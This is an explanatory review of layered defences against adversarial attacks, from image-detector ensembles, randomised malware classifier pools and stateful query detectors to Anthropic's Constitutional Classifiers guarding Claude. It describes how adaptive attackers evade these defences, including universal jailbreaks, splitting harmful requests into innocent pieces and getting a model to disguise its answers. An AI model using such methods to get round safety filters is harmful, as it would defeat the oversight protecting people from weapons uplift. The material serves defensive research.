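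All three detectors protected the same classifier, which may have raised the transfer rates. *RAID* (2025) measured transfer between seven separate detectors of AI-generated images and found that it depended largely on whether the detectors belonged to the same family of network designs. Images built to fool one detector fooled any of the others at most 34.5% of the time, and images built to fool another did so at most 18.5% of the time.

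Attackers can also build an image against several networks at once, hoping it will fool one they have never seen. According to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), such attacks consistently worked well against convolutional networks, a long-established design for images, but their success varied more against transformers, a newer design. Mixing the two designs may therefore help against attackers who rely on transfer between networks.

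### When an increase in distortion matters

A distortion of 0.11 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about half a step on the scale of 0 to 255, and a distortion of 0.18 changes each by about 0.8 of a step. Neither change would be visible. By the same calculation, the change to each pixel of an MNIST digit rises from about 13 steps to 23 for the specialists. He and colleagues call these changes imperceptible too, though some may show up as grey smudges that leave the digit readable.

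Forcing an attacker to use more distortion stops the attack only if the distortion then exceeds what the attacker can tolerate. If people notice distortions above 0.5, raising the average distortion needed from 0.11 to 0.18 makes no difference, but if they notice anything above 0.15, the same increase would expose the average attack. Some images need more distortion than the average, so even a small increase may push a few of them over the limit. If no person looks at the image, distortion matters only when it makes the image less useful to the attacker.

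Queries and computing time limit attackers differently from image distortion. If a defence increased either by 60% per image, an attacker with a fixed budget of queries or time could make over a third fewer attacks, even if each one still needed little of either. He and colleagues' results support their conclusion about the distortion of these images, but they do not show that a 60% increase would be negligible for everything an attack requires.

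### Many weak defences

One reply to the Berkeley experiment is that its defences had too few parts, and that those parts were too similar. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) proposed combining many weak defences that differ by design. Each one transforms the image, for example by rotating, blurring or compressing it, and passes it to a classifier trained on images transformed in the same way. The system then takes a majority vote or averages the outputs. The team built 72 weak defences for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

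The results depended heavily on what the attacker knew. Against images built to fool an undefended network, ATHENA usually made fewer errors than two leading defences. Other attackers queried the target to train a substitute network, then built images to fool the substitute. At medium strength, 60% of these images fooled a version of ATHENA with 12 weak defences, compared with 72% for an undefended network.

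An attacker with full knowledge attacked all 22 weak defences, combined by majority vote. The attacks succeeded 7.4% of the time with a low limit on distortion and 71.8% of the time with the highest limit. Each image at the highest limit took 34 seconds to build, 170 times as long as against the undefended network. That delay hardly matters to someone who needs one image, but a million images would take more than a year on the same machine, rather than two or three days.

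These figures are also upper bounds on what an attack requires, and they come from a crude search. It attacked the weak defences one after another, using a quick method that He and colleagues had warned against relying on in tests. Meng and colleagues also tried a search that targeted the weak defences together. It succeeded more often as the attacker learned about more of them, without adding distortion, although it took longer.

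Meng and colleagues argue that heavily distorted images are easy to detect, and report that Feinman's detector, used as an additional check, caught 89.8% of those from the full-knowledge attack on MNIST. Their attacker did not try to evade that detector. In the Berkeley experiment, images built to fool the other two detectors had fooled Feinman's more than 90% of the time.

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) investigated whether the protection of an ensemble with 72 transformations came from the number of models or from the transformations. Images built against one model that used a reversible transformation, such as rotating or flipping the image, fooled another such model 59.71% of the time on average. Attacking one of these models reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to an average of 32.64%.

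Blurring and compression are irreversible because they destroy some of the information in the image. Ensembles that used them did somewhat better, with an accuracy of around 50% against images that transferred from other models. Adding more models made little difference. Liao and colleagues concluded that the ensemble gave limited protection, and that most of it came from the irreversible transformations.

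### Training networks to differ

Another way to get diversity is to train networks to differ from each other. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated thirteen published defences, including three such ensembles, against attackers with full knowledge of the defence. It measured accuracy under attack, the share of images the defence still classified correctly.

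| Ensemble | How the networks differ | Original figure | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Swami | Each learns a different way of dividing the categories into two groups | 57% | under 5% |
| Pang and colleagues | Training rewards them for ranking the wrong answers differently | 48% | 0% |
| Sen and colleagues | They calculate with different numerical precision | 13.5% | 1.5% |

The re-evaluation found a much lower accuracy for the third ensemble than the original test did, even though that test allowed about three times as much distortion.

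Pang and colleagues had tested their ensemble with several attacks, but the main ones ran for only 10 steps. Making each step three times larger cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating it from different starting points cut it to 7%. A different type of search cut it to zero. The many attacks in the original paper had given little extra assurance because several worked in almost the same way and so missed the same weaknesses.

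The training method rewards the networks for differing on the training images, which does not ensure that they will differ on images an attacker builds later.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that "ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak". They argued that a convincing claim for these techniques needs a strong test by an adaptive attacker, but did not claim that the techniques have no merit.

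### Training the ensemble as one system

*Adversarial training* has held up better. It repeatedly attacks a network during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered images. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) compared several ways of using it with ensembles on CIFAR-10 in *Strength in Numbers*. The attacker had full knowledge and could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255.

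| Defence | Accuracy after a 500-step attack |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One larger adversarially trained network | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% |

The second ordinary network did not help. Two separately trained networks did no better than one larger network of about the same total size. The pair outperformed the larger network only when the researchers attacked and trained both networks as a single system, and then by only 5 percentage points. The protection also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95% to 87%.

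In a jointly trained ensemble of four networks, the individual networks were between 24% and 44% accurate under attack, while the ensemble was about 49% accurate. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each network may be more confident on the images where it resists attack, and so influence the ensemble's average more on those images. An operator who buys filters from several vendors usually cannot train them together.

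### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, looked for diversity inside a single network. They observed that when an attack makes the network's final output wrong, predictions from its intermediate layers are often still correct. Their defence gives the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from layers at several depths.

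"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" combines predictions with a rule called CrossMax instead of averaging them, because an attacker could raise one score until it outweighed all the others, much as text from a game did in Cylance's scoring. CrossMax first rescales the scores so that no single prediction or category dominates. It then takes a middle or lower-ranked score for each category, such as the third highest. The paper reports accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under a standard set of attacks, without adversarial training.

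Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system from its published code. It scored 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the standard attacks, but attacks adapted to the defence reduced these scores to 11% and 14%. The random noise and CrossMax had caused *gradient masking*, in which the gradient no longer points towards images that fool the network, so a search that follows it fails even though such images exist.

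The researchers got around this partly by building images to fool a version of the defence that averaged the predictions. Many of these images also fooled the version with CrossMax, so the rule, which was designed to stop one prediction from dominating, had mainly made the defence harder to test.

Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack code in the first version of this evaluation had made changes up to 20 times larger than the limit. He argued that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attacks stay within the limit. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version, which credits Fort with finding the error. Both are above zero, but the CIFAR-10 result is well below the 52% that Grefenstette and colleagues' jointly trained pair achieved on the same dataset with the same limit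 on distortion.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Combining weak detectors has not produced a strong defence against attackers with full knowledge. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains the main method that withstands adaptive attacks. But adversarial training is hard to apply to larger models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against kinds of alteration left out of the training. The paper concludes that no existing defence is satisfactory for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

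*Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that detecting altered images can be as hard as classifying them correctly when the attacker knows the whole defence. It adds that detectors that work against fixed attacks may fail once the attacker also uses the detector's score to guide the search. He and colleagues exploited this weakness in 2017.

*Learning from Peers* (2025) describes a shift in ensemble research towards combining diversity with adversarial training. Some newer methods try to reduce shared weaknesses directly instead of rewarding different answers. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists one that makes the networks' gradients less alike and another that measures diversity by the vulnerabilities the networks share. Tramèr and colleagues did not include either method in their re-evaluation.

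Making each network stronger can make the ensemble less diverse. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on ensembles, reports that networks which reacted less to small changes were individually harder to fool, but that images built to fool one network were more likely to fool the others. A training method it proposes, LOTOS, reduced this transfer and made the ensemble more resistant to attackers who had no access to its internals.

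Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar problem across 36 image models. Images built to fool adversarially trained models fooled other models more often than images built to fool ordinary ones. Attackers who practise on a published, hardened model may therefore attack other systems more successfully. This may also help explain why Grefenstette and colleagues gained only 3 percentage points by adding a second, separately hardened network.

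*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that no single defence resisted both attacks on a file's numerical features and attacks that rewrite the program while preserving what it does. It suggests training a separate detector against each type of attack and flagging a file if either detector does. The aim is to make the changes needed to evade one detector conflict with those needed to evade the other. The paper does not test this combination and cautions that it could increase the false positive rate.

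## Changing the model that answers and watching who asks

Most attackers in the image experiments knew the networks' weights and did not need an oracle. An attacker without the weights usually has to send test inputs, and an operator can try to make the answers less useful. One approach is to vary which model answers, so that the attacker is not always testing the same target. Another is to store past queries and look for the long runs of similar inputs that a search produces.

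### Why an operator might choose at random

Security engineers call a defence that keeps changing its configuration a *moving-target defence*. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, give a reason to make the changes random. In their model, a defender chooses a classifier and an attacker chooses what to send. An attack v earns the attacker

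R(v) − c if the classifier flags it, and R(v) if it does not,

where R(v) is the reward from the attack and c is the cost of being detected. The attacker keeps the reward even after detection, as when a malicious app earns money before the app store removes it. The defender gains whatever the attacker loses, but also pays for false alarms.

Suppose an app store faces two kinds of fraudulent app. A bold app earns its author 6 and a modest one earns 4, and detection costs the author 5 (the numbers are invented). The store has a loose classifier that flags only bold apps, and a strict one that flags both kinds but also more legitimate apps. The author's payoffs are as follows.

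| | Loose classifier | Strict classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bold app | 1 | 1 |
| Modest app | 4 | −1 |

If the store always uses the loose classifier, the author submits modest apps and earns 4. If it always uses the strict one, the author does better with bold apps. The loose classifier also catches bold apps, with fewer false alarms, so the store has a reason to switch back, and then the author does better with modest apps again. Neither fixed choice is stable, as long as modest fraud is harmful enough to justify the strict classifier's false alarms.

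If the store uses the strict classifier on a random 60% of apps, a modest app earns 4 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 on average, the same as a bold one. The author earns no more than against the strict classifier alone, but the store has only 60% of the extra false alarms. The strict classifier could be the loose one plus a second layer under an any-layer rule, in which case the store runs the second layer on 60% of the apps.

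The exact probability matters. At 50%, a modest app earns 1.5 and becomes the better choice for the author. At 70%, the store gets more false alarms without any further deterrence.

Dritsoula and colleagues find that the defender must randomise in their general model too, but need only choose among a small set of simple classifiers. Each flags every attack whose reward exceeds some level, as the loose and strict classifiers do. The boundary in logistic regression has the same shape whatever the attacker stands to gain.

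These results depend on c. If the author can open a new account for free, a modest app earns 4 whichever classifier the store uses, and randomising deters nobody. The model also leaves out filters that block an input before it does any harm. Such a filter also denies the attacker the reward, but they may be able to try again.

### StratDef's pool of malware detectors

*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) applied the idea to malware. The system keeps a pool of models and picks one at random, with unequal probabilities, to classify each file. No other model checks the file, so StratDef is an alternative to stacking layers. It answers about as fast as a single model, whereas a voting ensemble can't answer until every member has finished.

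Most of the work happens before the system goes into service. The operator trains many candidates, including neural networks, decision trees, random forests and support vector machines (a type of model that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible). Some of the candidates have had adversarial training. The operator then builds altered malware, tests every candidate on mixtures with different shares of it, and calculates a score for each:

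accuracy + F1 + AUC − false positive rate − miss rate.

F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Rashid and Such tried two ways of filling the pool from these scores. "Best" takes the five highest-scoring models, even if they are all of one type, and "Variety" takes the highest-scoring model of each type.

They also compared three ways of setting the probabilities. The simplest gives every model an equal chance. A ranked method makes each model's chance proportional to its rank, counting up from the worst. In a pool of five, the best model answers 5/15 of the queries (33%) and the worst 1/15 (7%). A game-theoretic method calculates the probabilities from how often each attack beat each model and how accurate each model is on ordinary files.

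The tests used 11,120 Android apps from 2010 to 2012 and 39,392 Windows programs, with half of each set malicious. The simulated attackers knew the training data and the features but not the models in the pool. They trained substitute models, altered malware until it fooled those, and relied on it also fooling the models in the pool. They changed lists of features rather than working programs, under rules meant to keep the malware functional. The strongest attacker used the altered samples with the highest evasion rates.

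At the highest intensity, when all the files were altered malware, the defences classified the following shares correctly.

| Defence | Android | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the same pool | at most 30% | over 90% |
| One model with heavy adversarial training | over 50% | over 90% |
| StratDef, best version | 52.6% | 100% |

An ordinary neural network caught only 7% of the Android files. The Windows attacks were weaker because attackers could only add features, whereas on Android they could also remove some. Rashid and Such also considered an any-layer rule, which they call veto voting, but set it aside because its false positive rate reached 25% on the Android apps.

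StratDef's result on Android still means that nearly half of the altered malware got through. It is also weak evidence for unpredictability, because these attackers sent files they had prepared in advance and never used StratDef as an oracle. If model i answers with probability pᵢ and classifies a share aᵢ of a fixed set of files correctly, the expected accuracy of the pool is

p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ.

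A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the best model in the pool would have done at least as well on average by itself. StratDef's lead over majority voting probably comes from giving robust models more weight than fragile ones. That would also explain why equal probabilities did worse than the other two methods. Rashid and Such acknowledge that heavily trained single models sometimes match StratDef, but they see an advantage in the operator not having to work out which model to deploy.

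Another experiment came closer to testing unpredictability. An attacker with no inside knowledge sent files to the target, trained a substitute on the verdicts and built malware to fool the substitute. On Android, this malware got past StratDef 16% of the time on average and 19% at worst, less often than it got past the other defences. On Windows, it got past StratDef less than 1% of the time, but got past a single adversarially trained decision tree more than 25% of the time. An operator who had chosen that tree for its adequate results on Android would have been badly protected on Windows.

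### Asking the same question again

The attacker in that experiment treated StratDef's answers as if they came from one model. An attacker who suspects a pool of models can send the same file repeatedly and count how often it passes.

Suppose each query goes to one of three models at random, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A file that beats only the third model passes 20% of the time. If the attacker changes it to beat the second as well, it passes 50% of the time, and a file that beats all three always passes. By submitting the same file 100 times, the attacker can estimate a pass rate of 50% to within about 10 percentage points. A fixed majority vote would return only "blocked" until the file beat two of the models. The random pool therefore reveals partial progress, as does a filter that reports which layer refused an input.

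Some attackers do not need the estimate. If a file passes 20% of the time, an attacker who needs only one success has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting it through in ten attempts. Against an attacker who can retry freely, a random pool offers little more protection than its weakest model. Under an any-layer rule with the same models, the attacker would need one file that beats all of them.

A file that beats every model in the pool passes whichever one answers. How hard such a file is to build depends on how well attacks transfer between models, as it does for an ordinary ensemble, and the Variety pools generally did better than the Best pools. Rashid and Such point out that adding models makes the pool harder for an attacker to work out but also makes it more likely that a vulnerable model will answer. The game-theoretic method sometimes settled on a single model, which made the defence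 a fixed target again. Against the strong attacker, it never used more than 30% of the selected models.

An operator with only one model can randomise its input instead. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add noise to each query before the model classifies it. In their analysis, protection depends on the ratio between the defender's noise and the changes the attacker makes to probe the model. An attacker can improve that ratio by making larger changes, but these reveal less about how the model behaves close to the original image. Repeated queries can also weaken this defence, as Lowd and Meek had warned about spam filters that give random wrong answers.

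The operator could store each verdict and return it whenever the same file arrives again. The attacker would then change one unimportant byte and get a fresh draw from the pool. To prevent this, the operator has to recognise queries that are nearly the same. Rashid and Such note that StratDef cannot detect an attack in progress, and suggest combining it with a *stateful defence*, which stores past queries and compares new ones with them.

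### Recognising a search by its near-duplicates

Microsoft's argument about observed testing also depends on recognising the tests. This is easier with image classifiers, because a search for an adversarial example usually changes the image a little at a time to see how the output responds, and so produces many nearly identical images.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) argued in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that defenders had neglected an advantage by judging each query in isolation. They proposed a system that compares each new image with the 50 most similar ones from the same account and bans the account if the average difference is too small.

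Banning accounts does little against an attacker who has several. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who needed 322 answers and opened a new account after each ban. The system caught six of the 328 queries, and the attack succeeded. The attacker could also have learned the limit beforehand and stopped just short of it on every account.

Blacklight, which Li and her co-authors developed at the University of Chicago, therefore ignores who sent a query. It compares each image with the recent queries of all users, by means of a compact fingerprint:

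1. Blacklight reduces the image to coarse shades, so that most tiny changes disappear. Each value x, on a scale of 0 to 255, becomes ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / 50⌋, where s is a secret random number for that position and the brackets mean rounding down. This leaves six possible levels. The secret numbers prevent an attacker from predicting which small changes will cross from one level to the next.
2. It writes the values out in one long row and slides a window along it, 20 values wide for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
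3. It calculates a hash of each segment, mixed with another secret.
4. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint. Because hashes look random, an attacker cannot tell which parts of the image they represent, but two nearly identical images will keep nearly the same 50.
5. If more than 25 of the 50 match those of any stored fingerprint, Blacklight rejects the query.

Unlike a single hash of a whole file, this fingerprint stays mostly the same after a small change. Moving one value to another level changes at most 20 of the 3,053 segments and, on average, less than one of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint.

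### Detection rates, false alarms and storage

Li and colleagues ran eight published search methods against classifiers for digits, traffic signs, and small and large photographs. Without a defence, most of the methods usually succeeded, after about 1,000 to 96,000 queries on average. The Blacklight defence detected every attack. It detected seven of the methods after two to eight queries on average and flagged more than 96% of their queries. The slowest method, Boundary, was first detected after 18 to 42 queries, and on three of the four tasks Blacklight flagged only 64% of its queries. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, and Boundary still failed after a million.

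The defence must also avoid flagging ordinary users who submit similar pictures. It wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million varied photographs. Among Flickr photographs that shared a search term, it flagged 0.37% on average and 1.01% for the worst term, "snail". Among frames from the same videos, it flagged 1.74%. The researchers had already removed exact duplicates from the Flickr images (about 1,000 per search term) and the video frames, although people often upload the same picture to a real service.

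Li and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook. At that volume, even a rate of 0.37% would mean about 1.1 million rejected images a day. They chose to reject single queries rather than ban accounts partly because a mistaken rejection does less harm to an innocent user than a mistaken ban.

A fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes and a million of them take about 2 gigabytes, so a day's images at Facebook's volume would need about 600 gigabytes. With a million stored fingerprints, checking a small image took 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and this time hardly grew with the number stored. Classifying the image took 50 milliseconds. The older account-based system took 12 seconds per check when it held a million queries from all users.

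No operator can keep fingerprints for ever, and Blacklight assumes that the operator clears the store every day or two. A patient attacker could stop after each rejection and resume after the next clearance. With daily clearances, the fastest attack would have taken 1,092 days.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how Blacklight worked. Attacks designed around the fingerprint succeeded up to 25% of the time when the researchers switched off the secret numbers in the first step, and never when the numbers were on. In the hardest test, attackers who knew the window length and the other main settings got their queries past the check, but they had to change the images so much that the answers no longer guided the search. The researchers concluded that an attacker has to choose between evading detection and learning something useful.

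Blacklight cannot detect an attacker who practises on a substitute model, because that attacker sends it no search queries. The Blacklight paper therefore suggests adding an adversarially trained ensemble to defend against transferred attacks. It also warns that a future search method that avoids near-duplicate queries would defeat the system.

### Attackers who learn from the rejections

A year later, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers can evade detection and still learn from their queries. The attackers did not know the secrets in the fingerprint, or even whether the target had such a defence. Each rejection or acceptance reveals whether a query was too similar to an earlier one, so the defence acts as an oracle for its similarity rule. The attackers used this information to keep their queries different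 enough to pass but close enough to guide the search.

The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for five attacks that both teams tested. The figures without a defence come from Li and colleagues, who required every attack to produce a particular wrong label. Feng and colleagues accepted any wrong label from SurFree and Boundary.

| Search method | No defence | Blacklight | Blacklight, adapted search | Average queries, adapted search |
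|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| HSJA | 100% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| QEBA | 99% | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| SurFree | 100% | 0% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary | 95% | 0% | 98% | 3,302 |

Adaptation did not make every attack effective. On larger photographs, the adapted Boundary attack succeeded only 38% of the time. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and at least one succeeded 98% of the time or more against each of the four stateful defences in the study, on every dataset. One of those defences protects a malware classifier for industrial devices, so the weakness is not limited to photographs.

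The attackers got around the account-banning system by spreading their searches over 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the method. They succeeded at least 98% of the time without having to disguise the searches.

The defences raised the number of queries an attack needed, but the attacker could easily pay for them. The NES attack on CIFAR-10 needs about 900 queries against an undefended model and about 1,500 against Blacklight. Commercial services typically charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the extra 600 or so cost less than a dollar. The largest increase that Feng and colleagues found would cost about $18. These sums leave out the risk of someone investigating the attacker's account, which matters more if the attacker cannot easily replace the account.

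When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight's similarity rule stricter, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small images. Every adapted method still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because the attackers spaced their queries further apart. The false positives became a problem for ordinary users before the wider spacing hindered the attackers' search.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) studies this conflict mathematically. For a broad class of similarity measures, it derives upper limits on how many attack queries a defence can detect at a given false positive rate. Developers had mostly chosen their measures and thresholds by trial and error, without knowing how much they could still improve them.

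Changing the fingerprint did not help much either. The adapted NES attack succeeded 99% and 96% of the time when two widely used methods of recognising similar images replaced Blacklight's own.

Feng and colleagues also layered two stateful defences, Blacklight and PIHA, which uses a different fingerprint. An adapted attack called Square beat Blacklight alone 93% of the time, PIHA alone 99%, and the pair 95%. The attackers did not need to know which defence had rejected a query, because they only had to find a spacing between queries that satisfied both, and a larger spacing tends to satisfy any rule based on close similarity. The two fingerprints differ in design, but both rely on a search producing near-duplicates. Using both would also add false positives.

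Since the attack relies on visible rejections, an operator could hide them by answering suspicious queries with random labels or noisy scores. Feng and colleagues are doubtful about this option. An attacker might recognise the false answers from their statistical pattern. An attacker who sends the same unaltered image twice may also get a wrong label the second time, which is a successful evasion with no distortion. For a filter, that would mean letting a harmful input through. Delaying the penalty instead of falsifying the answer avoids this problem, but the attacker receives genuine answers until the penalty arrives.

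## Anthropic's layered filters around a language model

Attackers who query an image classifier want it to return the wrong label, whereas those who query a language model usually want the text of its answer. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making chemical weapons, but some prompts, called *jailbreaks*, still get a model to give help it should refuse.

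Anthropic surrounds its Claude models with classifiers that check the conversation and can cut off an answer. It has tested several generations of these filters by *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. In these tests, the attackers try to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Why breadth matters more than a single success

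A jailbreak that gets one answer may be of little use to someone making a weapon, because the process involves many steps. Occasional successes are also hard to use for someone without scientific training, who often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on the *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field and could help such a person through the whole process.

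The most successful attacker in their study got fully detailed answers to six of ten test questions. If a project needs ten answers and each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a jailbreak that works 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model and call it illustrative. Real attackers can improve their chances by retrying failed questions with other jailbreaks, and attempts at related questions probably succeed or fail together.

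### The first generation

Anthropic published the first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. The name comes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of a list that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A language model used this list to write *synthetic data*, meaning artificial questions and answers for each category. Anthropic then made more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also added harmless questions to limit false positives. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

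Anthropic used the data to train two language models as filters. An input classifier checked the user's prompt. An output classifier scored Claude's answer again after each new *token* (a word or part of a word), so the system could stop the answer in the middle of a sentence. Either classifier could block the exchange, which is an any-layer rule, and Claude's own refusals were a further layer.

Anthropic first invited 405 outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them took an active part. They knew how the system was built and tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with an uncertainty range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

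The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for a real service. The test also exposed a weakness outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer.

Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with some of the layers removed.

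| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Claude's own refusals | about 14% |
| Refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusals, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

Even with no protection, only 16% of the prompts worked. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the attackers had changed the questions so much to get past the filters that the answers no longer contained the harmful detail.

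The output classifier blocked three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the input classifier. We can't tell from this whether the two fail independently, because the comparison leaves out how many attacks the output classifier would have missed by itself. The attackers also wrote their prompts to get past both filters at once. If they had faced only the input classifier, they would have concentrated on it, and more than 2% of their attacks would probably have got through.

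For regular use, Anthropic built a version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is small enough to be due to chance, but at that rate a service with a million conversations would refuse 3,800 more of them.

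In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

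Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could retrain them and investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them. However, real attackers are not limited to seven days.

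### What each filter could see

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the first generation of classifiers. One splits a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent, so the input classifier doesn't block them. The other gets Claude to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that only someone who has read the question can recognise the harm, and the output classifier never received the question.

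Such disguises also make Claude less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of this type on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, but only 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the separate filters with a single *exchange classifier*, which checks the question, then checks it together with the answer as the answer is generated. It takes about 50% more computation than the old filters. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the old filters and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

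Attackers found fewer than half as many high-risk jailbreaks per query in the new design, but with only two cases the comparison is uncertain. If every query had the same chance of success against both systems, the exchange classifier would still do this well about one time in four. A stronger reason to expect an improvement is that the exchange classifier has the information that the output classifier lacked.

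Unlike an output classifier, which receives only Claude's words, an exchange classifier also receives the attacker's. Text that misleads an input classifier may therefore mislead the exchange classifier too, so their failures may be correlated.

For this reason, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, did not show the question to the output classifier in the open pipeline of filters they built in a project led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The pipeline stopped a standard set of attacks on the most harmful test questions, but an attack aimed at each layer in turn succeeded on 71% of those questions. Hiding the question from the output classifier was therefore not enough to protect the pipeline. McKenzie and colleagues did not test a version in which the output classifier saw both the question and the answer, so their result does not settle which design is better.

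An operator could use both an exchange classifier, which looks for harm that only becomes clear from the question and answer together, and an output classifier, which the attacker's text cannot reach directly. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but chose the simpler design. A second classifier would need more computing and, under an any-layer rule, would add false positives. It would be worth adding if it caught enough of the attacks that the exchange classifier misses, but their red-teaming did not measure how many it would catch.

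### Screening all traffic with a probe

Anthropic next used a cascade to reduce computation. A small classifier, about a third the size of the main one, checked every exchange and escalated about 10% of the traffic to the main classifier. If checking all traffic with the main classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the small classifier takes about 0.33 and checking the escalated traffic takes 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The small classifier uses 77% of that total, so any further large saving had to come from the first stage.

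The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. When Claude processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which are used to compute what to write next. The probe uses logistic regression to turn a weighted sum of these activations into a probability. Microsoft's monotonic classifiers do the same with a file's features, but the probe's weights, unlike theirs, can be negative.

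The probe needs very little computing because Claude already calculates the activations. In Cunningham and colleagues' example using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

The training examples have one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may start in exactly the same way as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate that shared beginning as half-harmful, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Anthropic therefore gives each position t in an exchange a different weight in training,

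w_t = e^(s_t) / Σ e^(s_k),

where s_t is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens and the sum covers all positions in the exchange. A position with a score of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then rate a harmless beginning as harmless without much penalty, as long as it recognises the harmful part later. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident alarm. Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents one odd word from setting off the filter.

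In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. This made the main classifier's share of the compute about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

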